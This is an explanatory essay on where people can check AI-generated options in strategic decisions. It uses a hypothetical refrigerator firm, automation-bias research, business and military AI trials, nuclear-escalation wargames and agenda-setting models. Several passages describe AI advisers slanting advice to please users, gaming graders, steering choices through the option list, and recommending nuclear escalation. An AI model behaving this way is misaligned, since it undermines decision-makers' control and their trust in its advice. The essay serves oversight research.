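# Human review of AI-generated options in strategic decisions: where to place checks and what they protect against

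## How a decision is made from AI-generated options, and where people can check it

A strategic decision is a choice with large stakes that is hard to reverse and whose quality may stay unclear for years. Examples include a company choosing which foreign market to enter and a military staff choosing which plan to follow. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Handbook of Decision Making*, credit the spread of the term to Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), who studied 25 decision processes in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*. Such decisions are also expensive and set precedents, and the people making them are often unsure even how to look for a solution.

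Software has helped with parts of decision-making for decades. A decision-support system gathers information and proposes or ranks options, but leaves the decision to people. Organisations now use AI systems in this role for very large questions, and have them draft the whole option set, meaning the list of alternatives that reaches the decision-maker, along with the figures and argument for each. People then judge the results, and how much this protects them depends on when they do it and what they can still see and change then.

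### One decision and five checkpoints

A hypothetical firm makes commercial refrigerators, sells them in its home country and wants to enter one foreign country. In a written brief, its managers ask an AI system to find the entry that would add the most revenue within five years for no more than a fixed amount of capital. The system collects market data, compares countries and returns four proposals: build a factory in Mexico, buy a competitor in Poland, appoint a distributor in Vietnam, or set up a joint venture in Indonesia. It recommends Mexico, and the board votes for it. Lawyers and engineers spend nine months on the plan, and then the firm signs a construction contract that it cannot leave without losing most of its money.

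A checkpoint is a fixed point in such a process where a person must judge the work so far before the process continues. The firm could place five checkpoints.

At the *objectives check*, someone asks whether the goal and the criteria are right. For example, the owners may care less about revenue than about no longer depending on a single economy. A neighbouring country whose economy rises and falls with the home market would then be a poor choice even if it bought many refrigerators, and the brief would need to be rewritten before the system starts.

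At the *option-set check*, once the four proposals are on the table, reviewers look for missing options. Nobody has proposed licensing the design to a foreign manufacturer, for instance, or staying in the home market. At the *evidence check*, reviewers test whether the facts and assumptions behind the proposals are true. At the *selection check*, the board chooses one option or none. If it only compares the four proposals with one another, it has already accepted that one of them will go ahead. The board can err by approving a flawed option (a false approval) or rejecting a sound one (a false rejection). The *commitment check* comes just before the signature. By then nine months have passed and tariffs or steel prices may have changed, so someone has to judge whether there is still reason to go ahead.

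Four of the five checks come after the AI system has generated its options. Only the objectives check comes earlier, and if the managers asked the system to suggest criteria for the brief instead of writing it all themselves, people are reviewing AI output at all five checks.

The scheme closely resembles one from decision analysis. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements for a good decision: a fitting frame for the problem, inventive alternatives, reliable information, explicit values, sound reasoning and commitment to act. Frame and values belong to the objectives check, while alternatives, information and reasoning correspond to the option-set, evidence and selection checks respectively. The two schemes differ on commitment, since *Decision Quality* requires it for a good decision, whereas the commitment check exists so that the firm can still withdraw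 its commitment.

The checkpoints fix only the order of sign-off, and people can think about the steps in any order. The teaching guide *Process for Making Quality Decisions* puts the frame first, since the other steps may be useless if the frame is wrong, but treats the order of information, values and alternatives as unimportant because each affects the others. Work on the Mexican factory will also return to earlier steps. A reviewer who learns at the evidence check that Vietnamese distributors want exclusive rights may think of a fifth option, which reopens the option set.

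When the best available option is missing from the list, the firm loses the difference in value between that option and the best one listed. This loss can be small. If licensing the design would have earned only slightly more than the Mexican factory, the firm loses only slightly by never having thought of it. Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares the six requirements to a chain and holds that a decision is no better than its weakest link. Taken literally, this is too strong, but it is right that no amount of care over evidence or selection will make up for a missing option.

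### What can be wrong with the options

The simplest failure is a factual error. For example, the system's figure for the Mexican market might include household refrigerators, which the firm does not make. A reviewer at the evidence check can find this error by opening the original source, and correcting it may be enough to rank Poland above Mexico.

An assumption shared by every option is harder to spot. Suppose all four forecasts assume that the firm can keep borrowing at today's interest rate. If the rate doubles, all four returns fall, perhaps by similar amounts, and the ranking hardly changes. Comparing the options therefore won't reveal the assumption, even though the right choice may now be to stay at home. Reviewers will catch the problem at the evidence check only if they examine what the forecasts have in common as well as the numbers in each. Otherwise, the firm may discover it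 at the commitment check, if rates have moved by then.

A missing option is even harder to catch, because reviewers have no figure or paragraph to check. Someone has to come up with the licensing idea from outside the list, and the option-set check is the place to do that. A veto at the end is a poor substitute, because the board can use it to stop the Mexican factory but not to replace the factory with a licensing deal.

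A misaligned recommendation is advice that serves an aim other than the decision-maker's, whether or not its facts are right. This can happen in two ways, which call for different checks. The managers may have asked for revenue when the owners wanted security, so the system pursued the wrong goal. The objectives check is meant to prevent this. Or the brief may have been sound but the system favoured something else, for example because the software's supplier had set it up to prefer projects that need more of the supplier's services. The objectives check would not catch this, and the evidence check might not either, since every number could be accurate. The board is most likely to catch it at the selection check, if it goes back to its own goal and asks why Mexico serves that goal better than the alternatives do.

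The last failure on the list is a weak case presented persuasively. The proposal for Mexico may run to twelve fluent pages and give an expected return of 14.2%, yet rest entirely on one old industry survey. It may contain no false statements. A reviewer who traces the estimate to its source will see how weak the evidence is, but one who reads only the summary may think the Mexican case is stronger than the Polish one because it is better presented. A real proposal can combine several of these faults, and good prose makes each of them harder to notice.

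### What "the human decides" can mean

In every version of this example so far, a person has approved the choice, but that is little evidence of how much the person controlled. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive published by the World Economic Forum, describes a procurement director who picks from a ranked list of suppliers. The director has full authority to choose, but the system has already filtered the evidence, ordered the candidates and set a default. The director's signature shows who is accountable for the decision, but not who shaped it. The article presents no measurements to support its argument, but its description fits the refrigerator firm's board.

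Two common phrases are meant to distinguish such arrangements. *Human in the loop* means that nothing proceeds until a person approves, and *human on the loop* means that the system proceeds unless a supervising person steps in. Many writers use the first phrase far more loosely. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical definition, which only requires keeping human input in the process "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice.

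*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a finer scale, with ten levels, in its study of how operators might share control of remote underwater vehicles with a computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the scale in condensed form. Applied to a firm, the condensed levels are as follows.

| Level | The computer's part | The refrigerator firm's version |
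|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Managers find and compare countries themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The system lists every country and every way of entering it |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Four proposals reach the board |
| 4 | Suggests one | Only Mexico reaches the board |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The system orders the factory after a yes vote |
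| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The system orders the factory on Friday unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The board hears about the order afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people if they ask | The board hears about it on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform people | The board may never hear about it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The board has no part |

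Levels 2 to 5 count as human in the loop, and level 6 counts as human on the loop. The firm is at level 3, with some of level 4 because the system marks a favourite. At any of the four in-the-loop levels, approval can be nominal, meaning that a person signs off without any examination that could have led to a refusal.

For strategic decisions, the scale has a serious defect at its lower end because level 2 presupposes a *complete* set of alternatives. That may be feasible for a robot arm with a few possible movements. For a firm considering expansion abroad, a system can list every country in the world, but not every combination of country, partner, timing and form of entry, or every good reason not to expand. In practice, a firm that believes it is at level 2 is at level 3 and cannot see what the system left out. Johnson and colleagues make the related point that the levels may not be in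 order at all. If a machine can filter the options and the person choosing among them has no other way to learn what they were, it is not obvious which of the two has more control over the decision.

They also recall that Sheridan and Verplank wrote the table for "a single elemental decisive step", whereas entering a country takes many steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addresses this by dividing the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the refrigerator firm, the AI system does nearly all of the first two stages and part of the third, while people do the fourth, so "the human decides" is true of only part of the third stage. The model has no separate stage for generating the options,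 which is the job the firm gave to the AI system.

Who generates the options seems to matter. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) varied how people and a computer divided the work in a dynamic control task. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The finding may not carry over to strategic decisions made with a language model, because the task gave quick results and the computer of 1999 had little in common with a language model. Still, it is a reason not to assume that involving people in drafting options necessarily improves them.

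More automation doesn't have to mean less control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's two-axis alternative to the single scale. It treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and designers can often aim high on both. The refrigerator firm could let the system draft forty proposals instead of four and still write the criteria itself, demand to see the options the system rejected, and keep the right to choose none. That firm might get the same number on the ten-level scale as a firm whose board approves a shortlist without scrutiny. Wilson and colleagues suggest more informative questions, such as whether the machine's suggestion arrives before or after the person's own contribution, what the person can see, and whether stepping in has any real effect.

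### Automation bias

A person with full power to refuse a machine's output may still follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to do so even when other evidence shows the output is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms: errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system did not alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow an incorrect instruction.

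Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a 1990s personal computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those who had worked without an aid from the start. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none, and 23% followed all six.

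Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed it when it was wrong, even with the correct reading on the same screen. General scepticism about a machine therefore does not by itself make people check a particular case. Participants with the aid still did better overall, getting about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with 84 without it. But their errors were concentrated in the few events where the aid failed, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

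The task was routine monitoring, so we can infer little about boards from the error rates. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether experience or training would help. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Kahn and colleagues call the bias a tractable problem and recommend, among other measures, qualification standards for users. They could both be right if training reduces the bias without removing it, but the review's findings are evidence against relying on a briefing about AI errors as a firm's main safeguard.

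### Why strategic decisions are harder to review than most

Skitka's participants had advantages that a board lacks. They faced 100 events in a little over an hour, and anyone could find the correct response to each one by reading an instrument.

A firm may enter a new country only once every few years, which is too rarely to learn how far it can trust its adviser. Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a success, three entries over perhaps a decade would hardly let the board tell an adviser who is right 94% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. The first would produce three successes in a row with probability 0.94³, or about 0.83, and the second with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

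The results also come late. Wilson and colleagues point out that the loop metaphor comes from robotics, where sensor signals produce motor commands and the sensors then detect the effects. Decision systems have no such built-in feedback. The refrigerator firm will learn how the Mexican factory performs some years after the vote, when it will probably have replaced the AI system that recommended the factory and some of the directors who agreed.

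Even then nobody will know whether the choice was right, because the firm never sees what the Polish acquisition would have earned. A sound decision can also end badly because of a currency crisis that no one had reason to expect, and a careless one can end well. McCombs' *Strategic Decision Making*, a guide from the University of Texas business school, therefore measures the quality of a decision by what went into it and not by its outcome, above all for strategic questions. Reviewers can examine these inputs before the signature, but two competent directors can still study the same proposal, disagree, and never find out who was right.

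Ji (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that some irreversible choices change the values by which people will later judge them, so better prediction would not be enough to know their outcomes. Ji is mostly concerned with people choosing a direction in life, and a factory is unlikely to change a refrigerator maker's values in this way. However, Ji's warning that a score or a probability can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty still applies to the firm. The 14.2% return on the Mexican factory looks like a measurement, but it depends partly on how competitors and governments will respond to a factory that does not yet exist.

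## Tests of the options AI systems propose

The refrigerator firm will not know for years whether 14.2% was a good estimate. Researchers who test AI advice cannot wait that long, so they use quicker measures. Some ask investors or other experts to assess the AI's options. Others use a business simulation with fixed rules, a crowdfunding campaign that ends within weeks, or a military exercise in which the organisers judge whether a plan would work. An option can do well on any of these measures and still be a poor strategic choice, but the tests reveal several kinds of fault that a reviewer should expect.

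### Business plans and new ventures

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reports one of the earliest results, which favoured AI. The study used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new firms money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan: the solution, the market and the way to reach customers. In February 2024, 250 people with investment experience rated the plans, seeing either the human or the AI version of each without knowing which. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and raters were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator.

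This advantage came entirely from the comparison with weaker plans. GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.29 standard deviations above those of entrepreneurs the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than those of entrepreneurs it had accepted. GPT-3.5 could turn a stated problem into a plan about as attractive as a good entrepreneur's, but a person had chosen the problem. The ratings also measure only how promising a plan looks on paper. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' plans to make the comparison fairer, but a weak argument in fluent prose could still have scored well.

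The same researchers had GPT-3.5 judge plans as well as write them. It scored 138 entries to a start-up competition, using the same rubric as the competition's judges, who were all venture capitalists or angel investors. Its overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.52. The correlation was highest for the financial plan (0.57) and lowest for innovation (0.21). The researchers also report that GPT-3.5's scores matched the judges' scores better than the judges' scores matched one another. That comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the model was compared with the average of several judges, while the judges were compared individually, and individual scores are noisier.

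*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI rankings with expert rankings in two studies of 60 business models each. AI had written the business models in one study, and people had entered them in a competition in the other. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent or biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations from different AI models, prompts and assigned roles tended to resemble those of the experts.

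Suppose each evaluation equals the option's true value plus an error shared by all the evaluations and an error of its own. Averaging *n* independent evaluations helps because it divides the typical size of the individual errors by √*n*, so a hundred evaluations reduce it to a tenth. The shared error stays the same however many evaluations the firm collects. If every model overrates factories because business writing praises them, the refrigerator firm can collect a hundred evaluations and get a very stable ranking that wrongly puts Mexico first. Agreement with experts does not rule this out, since the experts may have read the same business writing.

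In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided the problem by using real outcomes. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers turned these into a ranking. The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the amounts the projects eventually raised. The human evaluators, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, achieved correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Combining human and AI judgements did no better than Gemini alone, although it is easier to identify the best model once the results are known.

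This result counts against human review on this task, because a manager who reordered Gemini's ranking would probably have made it worse. But the models only ranked projects that people had devised, and money raised within weeks is a poor guide to profit years later. Entering a country is also a different kind of problem. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the editors' introduction to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, separates forecasting from existing patterns, where AI is already strong, from judging actions that a firm has never tried. Ranking Kickstarter projects is the first kind, since a new project resembles thousands of earlier ones. Entry into a market with unfamiliar institutions, such as the refrigerator firm's first factory in Mexico, is the second kind, and the editors leave people to judge whether experience from elsewhere applies.

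### A simulated battery company

Strategic choices also build on one another over years, which a one-off ranking cannot test. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, therefore tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a teaching simulation in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer one the rest. Sales of the old technology start to fall around the fourth year. The new one pays off only after several years of research spending, and a player who shifts to it too early runs out of cash. Each year the model set prices, sales forecasts and research budgets and explained its reasoning. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that models could not simply recall published advice on how to win.

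The score combines total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Allen and McDonald rescaled each measure *x* to (*x* − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the worst and best results in the data, and then averaged the three. A run that had the best result on all three measures would score 1.

Several models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. The later and generally more capable GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all fell below that average, partly because they favoured the core business and neglected the new technology. In one case, GPT-5 stopped research on the new technology, citing its long lead times and poor fit with current market demand. A board could easily accept that reasoning in any single year, since the fault is visible only across the whole sequence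 of decisions.

This may not have been a fault, because the instructions did not say which result to maximise, and a model that aims for profit will lose points on the other two measures. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so the vague goal does not fully explain their results. But o3-mini, which had scored highest with the open-ended instructions, did much worse. It overspent on the new technology, sacrificed the profits that paid for it, and lost its simulated job early. That drop is a good reason to review the instructions at the objectives check.

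The comparison with students is less controlled than the comparison between models, because the students were taking a course on this kind of dilemma and played at home. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, so the results cannot show whether the models of late 2026 still favour the core business.

### Goals and fashionable strategies

If managers also ask an AI system to suggest goals, it can introduce faults before there are any options to review. *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement* summarises a study of AI-generated objectives published in *Decision Analysis*. Researchers from American University and Management Center Innsbruck had several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2, write objectives for decisions from six published studies. They used nine criteria to compare the results with lists written by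 professional decision analysts. The AI objectives were often reasonable individually, but the sets were incomplete and repetitive, and they mixed means with ends even when the models were told not to.

Faults in a list of objectives can change a decision. Suppose an AI system gives a refrigerator firm three objectives: lower labour costs, higher margins and a factory close to customers. Lower labour costs matter to the firm mainly because they raise margins, so a scoring system that includes both counts one benefit twice and favours countries with cheap labour. A factory close to customers is only a means of serving them, and treating it as a goal rules out licensing before anyone has considered it. The list also omits the owners' wish to depend less on a single economy. Reviewers could then check the options carefully against the wrong criteria.

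Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of the method behind the nine criteria, commented on two of the AI lists. He thought both were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit to use in a proper analysis. The lists improved significantly when the researchers had the models reason step by step and then revise their work in response to a critique. A firm can therefore fix some of the faults with better prompting, but it still has to ask the owners what they want.

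Models may also offer the same strategy to very different firms. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) reports how ChatGPT, Claude and other models responded to seven common business dilemmas. Whatever the company's situation, the models mostly chose standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. Levina (2026) describes the choices as almost uniform across thousands of simulations. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers compared such a model to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant and warned that it will not object when everyone else is comfortable.

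The four proposals at the option-set check may therefore be less varied than they look. The countries differ, but all four could rest on the same fashionable idea, such as selling a premium product. Asking a second model may not help, because the same leanings appeared across models. The preference for the long term also seems to conflict with the battery simulation, where several leading models cut long-term research to protect current profit. Both findings can be right because the tasks were different, but a firm should not assume that a model will draft options in line with the principles it endorses when asked.

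### Military courses of action

Military staffs typically prepare several *courses of action*, each a worked-out plan, and a commander chooses among them. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for preparing these plans in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

The task in DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes, so the tools were about 400 times faster per plan. However, Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the work, said that not all of the AI plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a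 plan might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloudy weather. He did not say how many plans had such faults, but he thought they were partly due to developers having only two weeks to build the tools.

An infrared weapon is a sensible choice on a clear day, so a reviewer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to see the mistake. The tools' speed does not make this check quicker. If an officer needs five minutes to check one plan, ten plans take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their own. The officer can save time by checking fewer plans or checking each one less thoroughly, but either lets more faults through.

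DASH-3, held that autumn, had much better results. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those made by people, who took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

Several things favoured the machine in this comparison. It set the best tool's 97% against 48% for the human participants in general. The Air Force scored the plans itself. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained that the exercise deliberately took staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Participants had to learn about 20 pages of new material, and many forgot parts of it. The company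 behind the best tool had reorganised all of it beforehand so that its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force's account omits the number of plans, the criteria for calling one viable and the other tools' scores. According to the account, the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Weather was the problem in the general's example of a bad plan in DASH-2, and the later result does not show that the tools can now account for it.

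Even if the 97% figure is right, a commander who receives ten plans has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, chance of getting at least one unworkable plan, assuming the faults are independent. Skitka's participants had a similarly reliable aid and missed many of its rare failures. "Viable" also means only that a plan could be carried out. A plan can use the right aircraft, fuel and weapons and still start a larger war than the government wants.

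### Escalation in simulated crises

Researchers have tested for misaligned recommendations by having models play or advise national leaders. Among these, a bias towards escalation is unusually easy to spot because each option has a known place on a scale from concession to nuclear war.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The table shows the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level. Each model made only 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

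| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to imitate accidents. This caused both of the all-out wars listed for GPT-5.2 in the last column, while Gemini chose its one deliberately.

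GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Testing GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose a concession, even when it was losing. If a staff used such a model to draft options, the leader might never see a concession among them.

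*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with separate questions instead of a continuing game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether extra sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

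The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. These rates are far lower than those in Payne's games, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne counts a game if a model crosses the nuclear line on any turn, and the average game had about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of crossing the line on each turn would do so in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of 16-turn games. Payne's figures are still well above that, and much of the remaining difference may be because the games have a winner and an opponent who also escalates.

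Variation between answers may matter more to a reviewer than the average. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A leader who asks only once cannot tell that the next answer might have been different. Repeating the question would expose this variation, but consistent answers are not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

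The extra sentences raised the nuclear share by up to 8.3 percentage points, with statistically significant increases for three of the eight models. Changing the country had a larger effect. The share averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias. Some countries threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and a good adviser would know that. A nuclear threat is a misaligned recommendation only if it conflicts with the leader's goals, and the benchmark has no correct answers for judging this and no human answers for comparison. The researchers cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

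They also added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts to test whether the fixed choices left out answers the models would prefer. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original list had offered only cooperation or refusal. Some of the apparent unwillingness to cooperate therefore came from the list that people had written. An incomplete list of options can mislead in either direction, whether a person or a machine writes it.

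### Whether simulated advice is real advice

An obvious objection to these crisis studies is that a model may make its choices only because it is playing a game. People also start nuclear wars in board games, and nobody takes this as evidence of what they would advise a president to do.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gives the objection some support. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent presented this as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. In the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs even when its side was already certain to win. Launch rates in games therefore poorly predict how often a model would recommend a launch to someone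 who asked in earnest.

These tests are still relevant, because a staff might present a real problem as an exercise, and a model may have no way to tell the difference. The advice also changed with things that have no bearing on whether a strike is wise. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with 30 runs in each condition. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. A planner who changed the reasoning language for convenience would have no reason to expect a different recommendation about nuclear war.

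The models that launched were also following their brief, which included their leadership's expectation of winning but didn't mention civilians or morality. Launching guaranteed victory at no risk. Almost any real government would care about the deaths, just as the refrigerator firm's owners cared about security when their managers asked only for revenue. The objectives check is where reviewers would correct such a brief. When Claude Sonnet held back, it often raised moral concerns that the brief had left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when prompted in Japanese, mostly held back because it judged the launch unnecessary.

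A model may also slant its advice to please the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. A model that infers that the chairman likes Mexico may therefore make the Mexican case look stronger than it is. These tests would not reveal this, because none includes a user with a favourite option. The closest evidence is from the battery simulation, where o3-mini overspent on the new technology once the instructions stressed it. The tests would also miss a model that had learned to seek high marks from whatever graded it in training, or one that deliberately steered a decision, if each of its options looked sound.

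## Formal models of where to check and why checking lapses

An AI system can steer a decision even when every option on its list is sound and the person choosing among them makes no mistakes. Decades before language models existed, economists studying budget votes and company hierarchies explained how this can happen. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real organisation, so the refrigerator firm cannot use them to estimate how large an effect to expect. They are more useful for working out which check would remove a particular fault and when a sensible reviewer will stop checking.

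### Power over the list of options

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local votes on public spending. A school board, for example, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's amount or zero. Only the board can make proposals, and it wants to spend as much as possible. It may want this in good faith, as when a school superintendent believes that the community needs more schooling than most residents want to pay for.

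Suppose the options lie on a scale from 0 to 100, which could stand for how much capital a firm commits abroad. The approver's ideal is 50, the status quo is 20 and the proposer's ideal is 90. The approver judges each option by its distance from 50. The status quo is 30 points away, so the approver will accept anything from 20 to 80, counting a tie as a yes. The proposer therefore offers 80, the acceptable option closest to 90. The approver makes no error in accepting it but is still 30 points from the ideal, so the whole benefit of the change goes to the proposer.

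The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. If the status quo were 40, the highest acceptable offer would be 60. If it were 10, the proposer could get the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. Similarly, a board that believes its home market is collapsing may accept almost any plan for expansion.

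A longer list from the same source doesn't solve the problem, because a careful approver offered 80, 85, 90 and 95 will compare all four and pick 80. An approver with the right to add an option can write in 50 and choose that. Even a mediocre addition helps. If the approver can only think of an option at 35, which is 15 points from the ideal, they will refuse anything above 65, so a proposer who knows this has to offer 65 instead of 80. The added option improves the result by 15 points even though nobody chooses it. The option-set check serves this purpose in the refrigerator firm, where the licensing deal could be worth proposing even if the board never signs it.

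Extra approval rights, however, can make the approver worse off. If rejection means 0, the approver will accept anything up to 100, and the proposer gets 90. If the proposer may go up to 30 without approval, the fallback becomes 30, and the approver will reject anything above 70, so the proposer gets only 70. Romer and Rosenthal found the same paradox in their referendums: most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, because voting no would then no longer close the schools.

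The example assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the approver will tolerate. An AI system that simply leaned towards 90 would propose 90, and the approver would refuse and stay at 20. To propose 80, the system needs information about the approver, which it might get from training on which past proposals won approval or from the brief. The refrigerator firm's managers stated the most capital they would commit, which is close to telling the system their limit. A second AI system would help only if it leaned another way, but Romasanta and colleagues found similar leanings across models.

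It is less clear how often control of the agenda decides the outcome in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that setting the agenda can be enough to determine a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that the limits of this range were still unknown.

### Formal and real authority

The approver on the 0 to 100 scale knows what each option is worth, but a board often does not. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal, such as a board, relies on an agent to find a good project, and either of them may or may not learn what the available projects are worth. A principal who learns this picks the best project. Otherwise, the principal approves whatever the agent recommends,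 because some projects are very bad and choosing blindly would be riskier. Nominal approval is then a reasonable response to ignorance, and telling the board to take its duties more seriously will not change it unless the board also learns more.

How much the principal investigates depends on how much it can gain. Let *B* be the value of the principal's favourite project, *e* the probability that the agent finds its own favourite, and *α* the share of *B* that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite. Without investigating, the principal expects *αeB*. Becoming informed is therefore worth *B*(1 − *αe*), and the principal increases its effort until the added burden equals the added expected gain. The principal investigates more when the stakes are higher, and less when the agent is more capable or its aims are closer to the principal's.

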